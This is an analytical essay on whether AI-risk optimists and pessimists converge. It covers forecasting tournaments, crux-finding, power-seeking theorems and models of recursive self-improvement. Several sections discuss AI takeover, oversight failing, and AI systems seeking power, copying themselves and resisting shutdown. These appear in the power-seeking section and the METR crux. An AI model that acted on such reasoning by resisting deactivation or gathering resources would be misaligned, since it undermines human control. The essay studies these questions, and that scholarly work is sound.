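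The project's case for modelling is that the two camps interpret evidence in different frameworks, and a model gives them something both can inspect. A user can change an assumption and immediately see what follows, without reading computer code. These are good reasons to expect clarification. The main example for the stronger claim, that models end stand-offs, is the agreement over California's oil platforms. The modellers say they saw such successes first-hand, but they also recommend the commercial software they used in the same article. An independent historian would have to establish what each organization wanted before it saw the model, and whether money or politics had changed in the meantime.

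### Starting from survival

Cappelen and colleagues derive four survival stories from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Scientific barriers or a ban would make the first premise false, while harmless AI goals or good oversight would make the second false.

This approach is meant to make sceptics explain how they expect humanity to survive, whereas Carlsmith's format lets them just object to parts of a disaster story. Each explanation faces its own difficulty. Scientific barriers would have to hold despite the money and talent going into AI. A ban would require worldwide agreement among countries that each stand to gain by breaking it. Harmless goals are hard to count on when AI systems may compete with people for resources. Oversight would have to become more reliable as AI systems become more powerful.

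The taxonomy is useful even without the rough probabilities that Cappelen and colleagues calculate for different kinds of reader. Two optimists who both say "we'll be fine" may find that they want different policies because one expects a ban and the other expects friendly machines. The first should prepare to use an AI accident to win support for a ban, and the second should look for ways to cooperate with AI systems.

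The format is no more neutral than Carlsmith's. Someone who gives each story and each requirement a 50% chance will get about a 6% chance of destruction from the four stories, because destruction requires all four to fail, but an 87.5% chance from Soares's three requirements, because survival requires all three to hold. The results also aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's figures, because Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and count the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as a failure to survive.

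### Did any of the reviewers change their minds?

The reviewers' published numbers don't show whether the report changed their minds, because Open Philanthropy collected only one set from each person and there is no matching set from before they read it. None of the summaries of their objections mentions a change of mind. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was not among the twelve reviewers, already roughly agreed with Carlsmith but reported a small change in the Alignment Newsletter. He filled in the six values without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, then decided he had been too low on premise 4 and raised his total to about 4%.

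A calculation can also fail to persuade the person who makes it. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a forum writer assigns probabilities to eleven claims and gets 37.5%. The writer thought this was far too high, so they made several further adjustments that lowered it to 3.38%. The final figure depended at least as much on the writer's sense of what was plausible as on the eleven claims.

Later writers have used Carlsmith's premises as a common outline. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's one by one. Thorstad had given Carlsmith's argument the lowest probability of any reviewer, but Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* cites the report as a source for one of the leading arguments for concern, so a critic can think an argument is worth answering without becoming more convinced by it.

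The clearest changes of mind are Carlsmith's own. He told Soares that he found some of his points compelling, and he later doubled his estimate, though it is unclear how much the review influenced the change. When the superforecasters' lower figures arrived in 2023, he moved "somewhat" towards them. Their written arguments had not affected him much, but he reasoned that if higher figures would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him at least a little less worried. He did not move further because he had already expected many thoughtful people to disagree with him, and because nobody has tested superforecasters over such long periods. He was especially unwilling to defer to them on premise 6, which he considers largely a question of ethics.

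## Do people who disagree about AI risk converge when they search for cruxes together?

Carlsmith's reviewers gave their probabilities separately and never had to defend them to one another. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies predictions about large risks, has twice paid people from the two camps to argue with each other, first in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and then in a smaller, more intensive project in 2023.

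### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts worked on 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They revised their forecasts in teams over four stages. FRI offered rewards for accuracy and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts about distant dates such as 2100 can't be scored in time to award a prize, so participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say on those questions, and FRI rewarded the most accurate predictions.

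Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters.

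Four months of discussion hardly changed participants' views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side "materially moved" the other. Few people changed their minds even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

The announcement adds that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. Measured as ratios, the gaps are nearly the same. The experts' median for extinction through nuclear war was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%, and their median for AI was about eight times as high. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Part of the dispute about AI may therefore be about how fragile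 the world is, which an argument specifically about AI would not address.

The dispute also did not depend mainly on when advanced AI will arrive. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

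### Why so few people moved

Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, called the failure to converge the tournament's "most puzzling scientific question". Several participants offered ordinary explanations in the discussion under FRI's announcement. One said that every task took longer than expected and that their teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. This participant often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the question by then. Another thought fading effort had contributed but bias on both sides mattered more, and wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. A third doubted that comment threads were adequate for such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls.

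The experts who stayed to the end may also have been unusual. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common concern.

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and overestimated how worried others were. Overestimating others' worry does look like bias. The pattern in the forecasts is weaker evidence, because someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

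### Eight weeks with the other side

Some readers thought the tournament had been an unfair test. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before, and could not absorb them in a couple of months alongside a dozen other questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a second project that FRI designed partly to test such objections.

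They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, AI safety researchers and others who knew the field, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned group.

The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The sceptics read background material, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. They summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes.

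| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics moved in different directions. Five raised their estimates and four lowered them (a sixth increase only corrected a typing error), so their median rose slightly while their mean fell. A change of 0.02 percentage points is weak evidence of a shift in opinion, because estimates of small risks can depend heavily on the answer format. When FRI surveyed the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower if people answered in odds instead of percentages. An FRI employee thought the format affected experts and superforecasters less, but nobody has measured by how much.

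Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the policy response to AI, since regulators and the public had begun paying attention after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. One of these three went from 21% to 18% after realizing they had left regulation out of their original reasoning, so the project may still have prompted that change. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had come to think that AI might take over without causing an existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason. FRI had no comparison group that skipped the discussions, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 25% to 20% would have happened anyway.

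### A narrow definition of catastrophe

The project counted only human extinction or a lasting collapse as an existential catastrophe. The collapse had to begin before 2100 and keep either world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. The project would not count a scenario in which AI systems permanently took all power from humanity but left a few hundred million people alive in a working economy, though Carlsmith's definition almost certainly would.

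The obvious objection is that this definition makes people who fear a loss of control look less worried than they are. For example, the participant who moved some probability from catastrophe to takeover may have been just as worried as before, but their lower estimate of catastrophe counts as convergence.

But the narrow definition explains only part of the gap. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant gave 32% and the median sceptic 1%.

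### How much is the answer to a question worth?

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for quick forecasts and studied four questions in more depth. Nearly all the questions would have an answer by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened.

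These answers give the value of information, which is how much a person expects learning the answer to move their credence. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, someone has a credence of 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their credence will fall to 6.2%, and if it does not, it will rise to 29.7%. These must average out to the present credence:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

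If they averaged 15%, the person would already have reason to lower their credence to 15%.

The project measured value of information on a logarithmic scale, which amounts to asking how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would remove. The uncertainty that goes with a credence p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and greatest when p is 50%. With logarithms to base 10, the uncertainty at 25% is 0.244. After the answer it will average 0.2 × H(6.2%) + 0.8 × H(29.7%), or about 0.232. So the answer would remove about 5% of the uncertainty, where a crystal ball would remove all of it.

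That example matches the typical concerned participant, whose single best question would remove 5.3% of their uncertainty. The typical sceptic's best question would remove 9.5%, but sceptics had much less uncertainty to begin with. Someone who starts at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. Sceptics who expect to change their estimates very little are therefore not necessarily closed-minded.

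### The best shared crux

The question that did the most to bring the two groups together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair of participants, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and would hardly change that estimate whatever METR found. Yael, from the concerned group, puts it at 22.9%, and would move to 30.5% if METR found these abilities and to 19.4% if it did not. The gap between them would therefore grow from 22.7 percentage points to 30.3 if METR found the abilities, and shrink to 19.2 if it did not.

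Yael puts the chance of a yes at 31.5% and Blake puts it at 15%, which the researchers combine into 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that combined probability gives an average gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than today. The project's figure is 21.48, apparently because it measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and converted the result back. By either calculation, the best shared crux would close only about 5% of the gap.

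Even this expected narrowing depends on whose probability we use. With Yael's own 31.5% probability of a yes, the average gap is still 22.7 points, because Yael's two possible credences must average to the current one. The gap is expected to narrow only if we give some weight to Blake's view that a yes is less likely. If the pair do end up closer, it will be because the testers found nothing and Yael became less worried, without Blake learning anything that Blake considers important.

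The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, but gave a yes only a 1% chance. FRI did not ask how people would respond to several surprising answers at once, so the questions together might close more of the gap than any one of them. People may also react differently in 2030 than they predicted in 2023.

The answers to other questions would drive the two groups further apart. One such question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimates of the risk had halved. This was among the most informative questions for the concerned group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered it would not change their estimates at all. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, so each group would learn most from a change of mind among people like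 themselves.

The participants also disagreed within their own camps about what some events would mean. If world output grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 would become more worried about AI, eight would become less worried and four would not change. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others saw it as a sign of dangerous AI to come. A better forecast of economic growth would not resolve this structural disagreement.

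### What the two groups learned about the dispute

The participants hardly converged, but they did clarify much of their disagreement. At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group's list of sceptical arguments closely matched the sceptics' own: extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is very hard, and the case for worry is mostly theoretical. The sceptics described the concerned group's case about as well, including the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to be careless.

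This resembled Caplan's ideological Turing test but was less strict, because the researchers compared the lists themselves and no judge had to guess who wrote which. Some participants complained that the other group misunderstood them, but the result makes it hard to blame the whole disagreement on ignorance of the arguments.

The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The medians were as follows.

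| When a bad outcome from AI occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole. With the deadline still at 2100, the wider definition reduces the ratio between the groups from about 170 to less than 5, though the gap in percentage points grows. The longer horizon then brings the totals to within 10 percentage points of each other.

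Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median forecast was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Some sceptics expected that a long tail of tasks would still need people and that AI would be slow to gain physical abilities.

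Several sceptics objected to the idea that they weren't worried. One considered a 1% risk high, and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity. Hadshar reports that in the earlier tournament, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks. The two groups' estimates of the risk still stayed far apart.

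### A similar map from podcasts

Koçak and colleagues argue that an observer can find the causes of such disagreements without months of meetings. They applied the method they had used on LeCun and Yampolskiy to 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, using language models to compare 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The models classified 82% of the pairs as having incompatible conclusions and searched for the premises behind each conflict.

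| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Current facts | 39% | 19% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |

A "basic" disagreement here is one that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. The speakers disagreed about what AI will do and why far more often than one would expect from how much they discussed it, and seldom disagreed about the present. FRI's participants also disagreed mainly about forecasts and how AI would behave, so two very different methods support the same broad conclusion.

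The podcast method leaves out some of what FRI found. Guests rarely say how they would react to a particular discovery, so nobody can calculate the value of information from a transcript. Because the method compares one premise with another, it would also miss disagreements between people who accept similar premises but differ in how far they trust a conclusion that depends on so many.

### Why explicit steps may not persuade a sceptic

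Rosenberg and colleagues found that this kind of trust was one of the deepest differences between the groups. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help predict the future. The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out when a more intelligent species arrived. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that sceptics generally see the world as more resilient, and that the groups disagree about how well humanity can coordinate.

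A rough model shows why distrust of long arguments limits what formalization can do. Suppose a reader thinks there is a probability r that an argument of this kind is a reliable guide. If it is, they accept its conclusion, a, and if not, they keep their earlier estimate, b. Their credence after reading is

r × a + (1 − r) × b.

Suppose an argument's conclusion is that the risk is 30%, and two readers both start at 0.1%. The reader with r at 80% ends up at 24%, and the reader with r at 1% ends up at 0.4%. Strengthening the argument until it supports a risk of 60% raises the second reader only to 0.7%. The two readers may agree about every premise, because r is not one of the premises.

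Formalizing the argument can raise r a little by ruling out mistakes in logic. It could also lower r, because a reader who distrusts long chains of reasoning can see how long this one is. The sceptics have some reason for their distrust. One concerned participant, summarizing the other side's case, wrote that arguments with many untested steps and vague concepts are "often wrong". Checking the record of such arguments in other fields could test that claim.

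The project came close to testing this when it asked participants to imagine that by 2030 someone finds a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who have thought about it carefully accept. The median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%. However, the concerned group would choose the experts who judged the solution, so the sceptics may have distrusted those experts as much as the theory.

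Sceptics would respond more to a demonstration. METR's finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, because it would confirm in real systems what theorists had predicted. A formal argument can help by stating in advance what to look for, but it takes the observation itself to persuade these readers.

### The forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. On this and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%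 and the experts 24.6%.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. But the experts did worse on some climate technology. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tons. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tons, and the experts' was 0.60 million. Overall, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate.

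Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicts no change. This gives some support to the sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly, although the rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends. Expecting slow change was most clearly wrong for AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the people who foresaw faster progress are also right about extinction. Across the whole tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks. A superforecaster who was badly wrong about the Olympiad has good reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but even when superforecasters imagined AI that could replace human labour by 2070, their median estimate of extinction reached only 1%.

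The next group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030, as will most of the cruxes from the 2023 project. Meanwhile, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) has assembled a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, and plans to survey them about once a month. Repeated surveys of the same people can show whether their views shift as AI improves, but showing whether an argument caused the shift would require a comparison group.

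## Have theorems and growth models settled any dispute about AI risk?

The sceptics in the 2023 project distrusted arguments with many untested steps. A theorem can remove doubt about the steps, and a growth model may reduce a dispute to a measurable number. Researchers have used a theorem to study whether AI systems would seek power, and growth models to study whether AI that does AI research would cause runaway progress.

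### Why most goals favour keeping options open

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different goals would find some of the same means useful, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. The worry that Carlsmith examined depends on this claim, called the instrumental convergence thesis. LeCun and others replied that people who fear power-seeking machines are imagining them as human.

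*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tried to clarify the dispute with a proof about Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of states and the actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function scores each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible reward.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it has to stay in room A forever. If it goes right, it can settle in either room B or room C. It maximizes its long-run average reward, so it goes to the room with the highest score. There are six ways to give the three rooms the scores 1, 2 and 3. A scores highest in only two of them, so going right is best in the other four.

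In the proof, swapping the scores of A and B turns any scoring that makes left the best choice into one that makes right the best choice. Every scoring that favours left so has its own partner that favours right. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that the side with more options cannot lose. Under certain conditions, the same holds whenever one branch contains a copy of everything the other branch offers. With 1,000 rooms on the right and one on the left, left would be best in only one of 1,001 arrangements.

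They define a state's power as, roughly, how well an agent starting there can do on average across many reward functions. If each room's score is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot stuck in room A can expect 1/2, while a robot free to choose between B and C can expect 2/3. Going right therefore gives the robot more power, and most reward functions favour it.

Being switched off is like being stuck in room A, because the agent cannot leave. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who meets a ghost gets one final outcome, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring. This requires no survival instinct, which is a good answer to the charge of treating machines as human, at least for ideal agents.

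### From optimal policies to trained systems

The proof applies to optimal policies in worlds with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The result about shutdown also assumes an agent that maximizes its average reward over an endless future. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that real tasks are rarely like this and that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. They also did not know when a power-seeking policy would disempower anyone else. They still expected their main conclusions to generalize, and wrote that these idealized agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible."

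The theorem falls short of a forecast mainly because "most" refers to all possible reward functions, while developers choose the ones they use. A developer who wants the robot in room A can give A the top score, and an optimal robot will then go left every time. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but we don't expect gibberish when we open a book. To forecast what trained systems will do, we would need to know which goals training tends to produce, and the theorem doesn't cover that. Turner and colleagues concede that designers try to specify good rewards, but suspect that rewards which avoid harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

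The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the world. Each of the three rooms is best in two of the six scorings, so going right wins only because it leads to two rooms, B and C. If the modeller treats B and C as a single room, the two directions tie. Someone who applies the theorem to shutdown has to decide how many different outcomes to count in which the system keeps running.

### What was left after the criticism

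Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asked what a rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He found three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving the agent's present desires, and towards choices that leave more choices open later. The third is close to Turner's result. But Gallow thinks these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's conclusion that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

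Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found "at least an element of truth" in the convergence claim but doubted that it would predict much. We often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. Timber and computer chips, for example, are useful for different purposes. Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since such power would help with almost any goal.

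Thorstad is more critical. In 2024, he raised five challenges to the leading power-seeking theorems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for AI risk needs a strong version of the convergence thesis and that none of the leading defences establishes that version. He separates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. For example, most people could achieve more of their aims with a senator's influence, but few run for the Senate.

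In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner himself softened his early claim that agents tend to seek control over the future, because one of the relationships he had proved was "a bit tautological". He later decided that optimal policies were a misleading way to think about alignment, and he added disclaimers to the paper.

His later work relies on retargetability instead of optimality. A training process is retargetable if changing a setting, such as the reward, can direct the resulting system towards different outcomes. If a developer can aim the robot at A, B or C equally easily, two of the three settings send it right, whether or not its policy is optimal. This is closer to how people build real systems, but the argument still relies on counting settings and doesn't predict which ones developers will use.

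There is little sign that any of this changed how worried people are. Thorstad and Tarsney had both put numbers on Carlsmith's premises before they wrote these criticisms, and their conclusions fit those earlier estimates. Thorstad's total was tiny, and he found no adequate defence of the thesis. Tarsney's total was close to Carlsmith's, and he found the thesis partly true. The claim itself did become narrower and more exact. Someone who cites the theorem now has to explain why a result about most possible rewards should apply to the few that developers choose.

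### When does research speed itself up?

The second dispute is at least sixty years old. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that at a workshop in July 2025, some experts thought automated AI research might accelerate dramatically, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

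*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why Good's conclusion does not follow. Better AI speeds up research, but each new idea may be harder to find than the last. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

Economists express this as the returns to research, meaning the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. If AI systems do all the research without duplicating one another's work, software that is twice as efficient provides twice as many researchers on the same chips. In that case, if returns are exactly 1 and the first doubling takes a year, each later doubling also takes a year. With returns of 0.5, the second doubling takes two years and the third takes four. With returns of 2, the second takes about eight and a half months and the third takes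 six, and in theory an unlimited number of doublings fits into about three and a half years. Real progress would reach some limit before then, but it could be very fast until it did.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares his estimate of the returns with several others. Ege Erdil, who doubts that an explosion is near, and two colleagues based their estimate on computer chess. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used computer vision, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied vision and language models.

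| Data | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Erdil's group) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Recent AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Four of the five ranges include 1, so they are compatible with both runaway progress and a slowdown. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill write that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize. They want better evidence than historical averages, including for their own side.

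### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

AI researchers might also run out of computing power for their experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can take the place of computing power. A standard formula for research effort with equal weights on the two inputs is

F = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

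where K is computing power and L is labour. If both start at 1 and only labour increases, research effort rises as follows.

| σ | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |
| 2 | 266 times | no limit |

Below 1, the shortage of chips eventually stops the gains, but the limit can be very high. Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a case like the second row, where unlimited superintelligent labour speeds up software progress about 30 times. Two people could agree that computing power is a bottleneck while one expects the pace of progress to double and the other expects it to rise thirtyfold.

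A commenter objected that the ratio of labour to computing power had already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this compelling and moved further towards a σ above 0.83 for this simple model, though he thought the objection was weaker if the scarce input is experiments close in size to the largest models. An argument about a model therefore changed his belief slightly, but the change concerned a parameter rather than the danger from AI.

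Davidson's essay quoted the research group Epoch AI as knowing of no good estimate of this key parameter. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to supply one from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, so σ should show up in how far the companies switched to using more of it. Their equation is

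ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant,

where H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of computing. If wages double relative to computing prices, a σ of 2.58 means that a company will use about six times as much computing power per employee. A σ of zero means that it will not change the ratio at all.

The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current model. Those experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

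On the first estimate, software progress could keep accelerating without more chips if returns to research are high enough. On the second, it could do this only if better algorithms made the next improvement easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Random error does not explain the difference, because the 95% ranges (about 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7) do not overlap even with the larger standard errors from their simulations.

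### Checking the estimates

One of Whitfill and Wu's checks gave a qualitatively different result, although they report that all the results were similar. When they calculated computing prices differently, the first model's estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1, though not by a statistically significant amount. The years they list for the four companies also add up to 25 observations, while their main results use 27.

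The data on research computing are a bigger problem. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and every year. In their second model, the number of large experiments is research computing divided by training computing, so it never changes in their data. They warn in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

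A ratio that changed over time could distort both estimates, though an error that was the same everywhere would be absorbed into the constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs, which would make the rest nine times as large as training. The two sources may define "research" differently, but that would also be a reason to doubt the data.

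Whitfill and Wu acknowledged these weaknesses, and a year later both co-authored Cunningham's paper, which calls their findings "inconclusive". Their work still clarified the dispute by turning the question of whether computing power would be a bottleneck into whether a particular number is above or below 1. But the answer depends on whether the scarce input is computing power in general or specifically large experiments, which is a structural disagreement.

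Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test, which favours the second model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which a company randomly varies how much research labour and computing power each team gets, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour, and the cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

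### Two more thresholds in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also calculated how much AI would have to help with research for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They assumed returns to research of 1 and measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their calculation, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

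They compared this with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so productivity rose by about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a twelvefold gain. They think even fourfold is an overestimate, so they conclude that AI progress had not reached self-sustaining acceleration.

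However, 9% is an average, and they expect the effect of each point to be rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the effect would be about 17% per point, above the threshold. It is hard to tell from one survey whether the industry is well below the threshold or has recently crossed it.

Tadepalli objects that the usual models treat research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He separates efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Both have to improve fast enough, because with efficiency gains alone, research is limited by the tasks that still need people, and with capability gains alone, a fixed supply of AI labour has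 to cover more and more tasks.

In his estimates, capability is probably improving fast enough, with returns of 3.45 against the required 1. Efficiency is borderline at 1.07, which is an average of several measures. The measure he considers most relevant would give about 1.36 by itself. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, 49% of the draws produced an explosion, but he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The simulation is more useful for finding which uncertainty matters most. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning σ would remove only 2%.

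The argument over σ still matters, because Tadepalli's σ is a different quantity. It measures how far research tasks can replace one another, and his model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. The two sides could agree on the number and still disagree about whether an explosion will happen. In Whitfill and Wu's model, any σ below 1 makes an explosion implausible, while in Tadepalli's, one can still happen at his central value of 0.61 because AI keeps taking over more of the tasks.

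### Are they arguing about the same quantity?

AI companies use other measures to report their own progress. Google DeepMind has set thresholds for how far its models can automate and accelerate AI research. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, DeepMind's documentation for the Gemini 4 Argon model lists both thresholds as not reached. FutureSearch judged that DeepMind was well short of its alert thresholds in October 2026, and put the chance of a reported crossing before the end of 2027 at roughly 31%.

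Yet in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could contribute more each year without speeding up progress enough to reach a threshold.

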